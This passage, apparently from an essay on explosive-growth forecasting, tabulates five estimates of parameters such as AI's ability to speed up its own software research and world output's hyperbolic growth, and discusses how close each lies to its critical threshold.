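| Growth is hyperbolic if machines do all research and all production, with land and minerals keeping 5% of income | r of 0.32 | 0.05 |
| AI can speed up its own software research with a fixed stock of chips (Tadepalli) | rS of 1.07, range 0.45–2.52 | 1 |
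| AI research already accelerates without more people or chips (Cunningham and colleagues) | 9% more productivity per index point | 15% |
| Growth is hyperbolic if people's share of tasks shrinks toward zero (Jones and Tonetti) | Φ of 1.40 in January, 0.95 in March | 1 |
| World output growth is hyperbolic (Roodman) | ε of 0.55, standard error 0.05 | 0 |

The conclusion in the first row would hold even if r were five times too high, but its weak point is the premise that machines can do everything. In the second and fourth rows, the estimates are so close to the threshold that ordinary errors can change which regime the model predicts, so a forecast of the regime is as sensitive to error as a forecast of a date. The estimate in the third row is further from its threshold, but Cunningham and colleagues find that it has been rising.

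Roodman's estimate lies eleven standard errors from the threshold, so it appears to be the safest of the five. But the standard error is valid only if the equation is right, and the same was true of von Foerster's margin of error.
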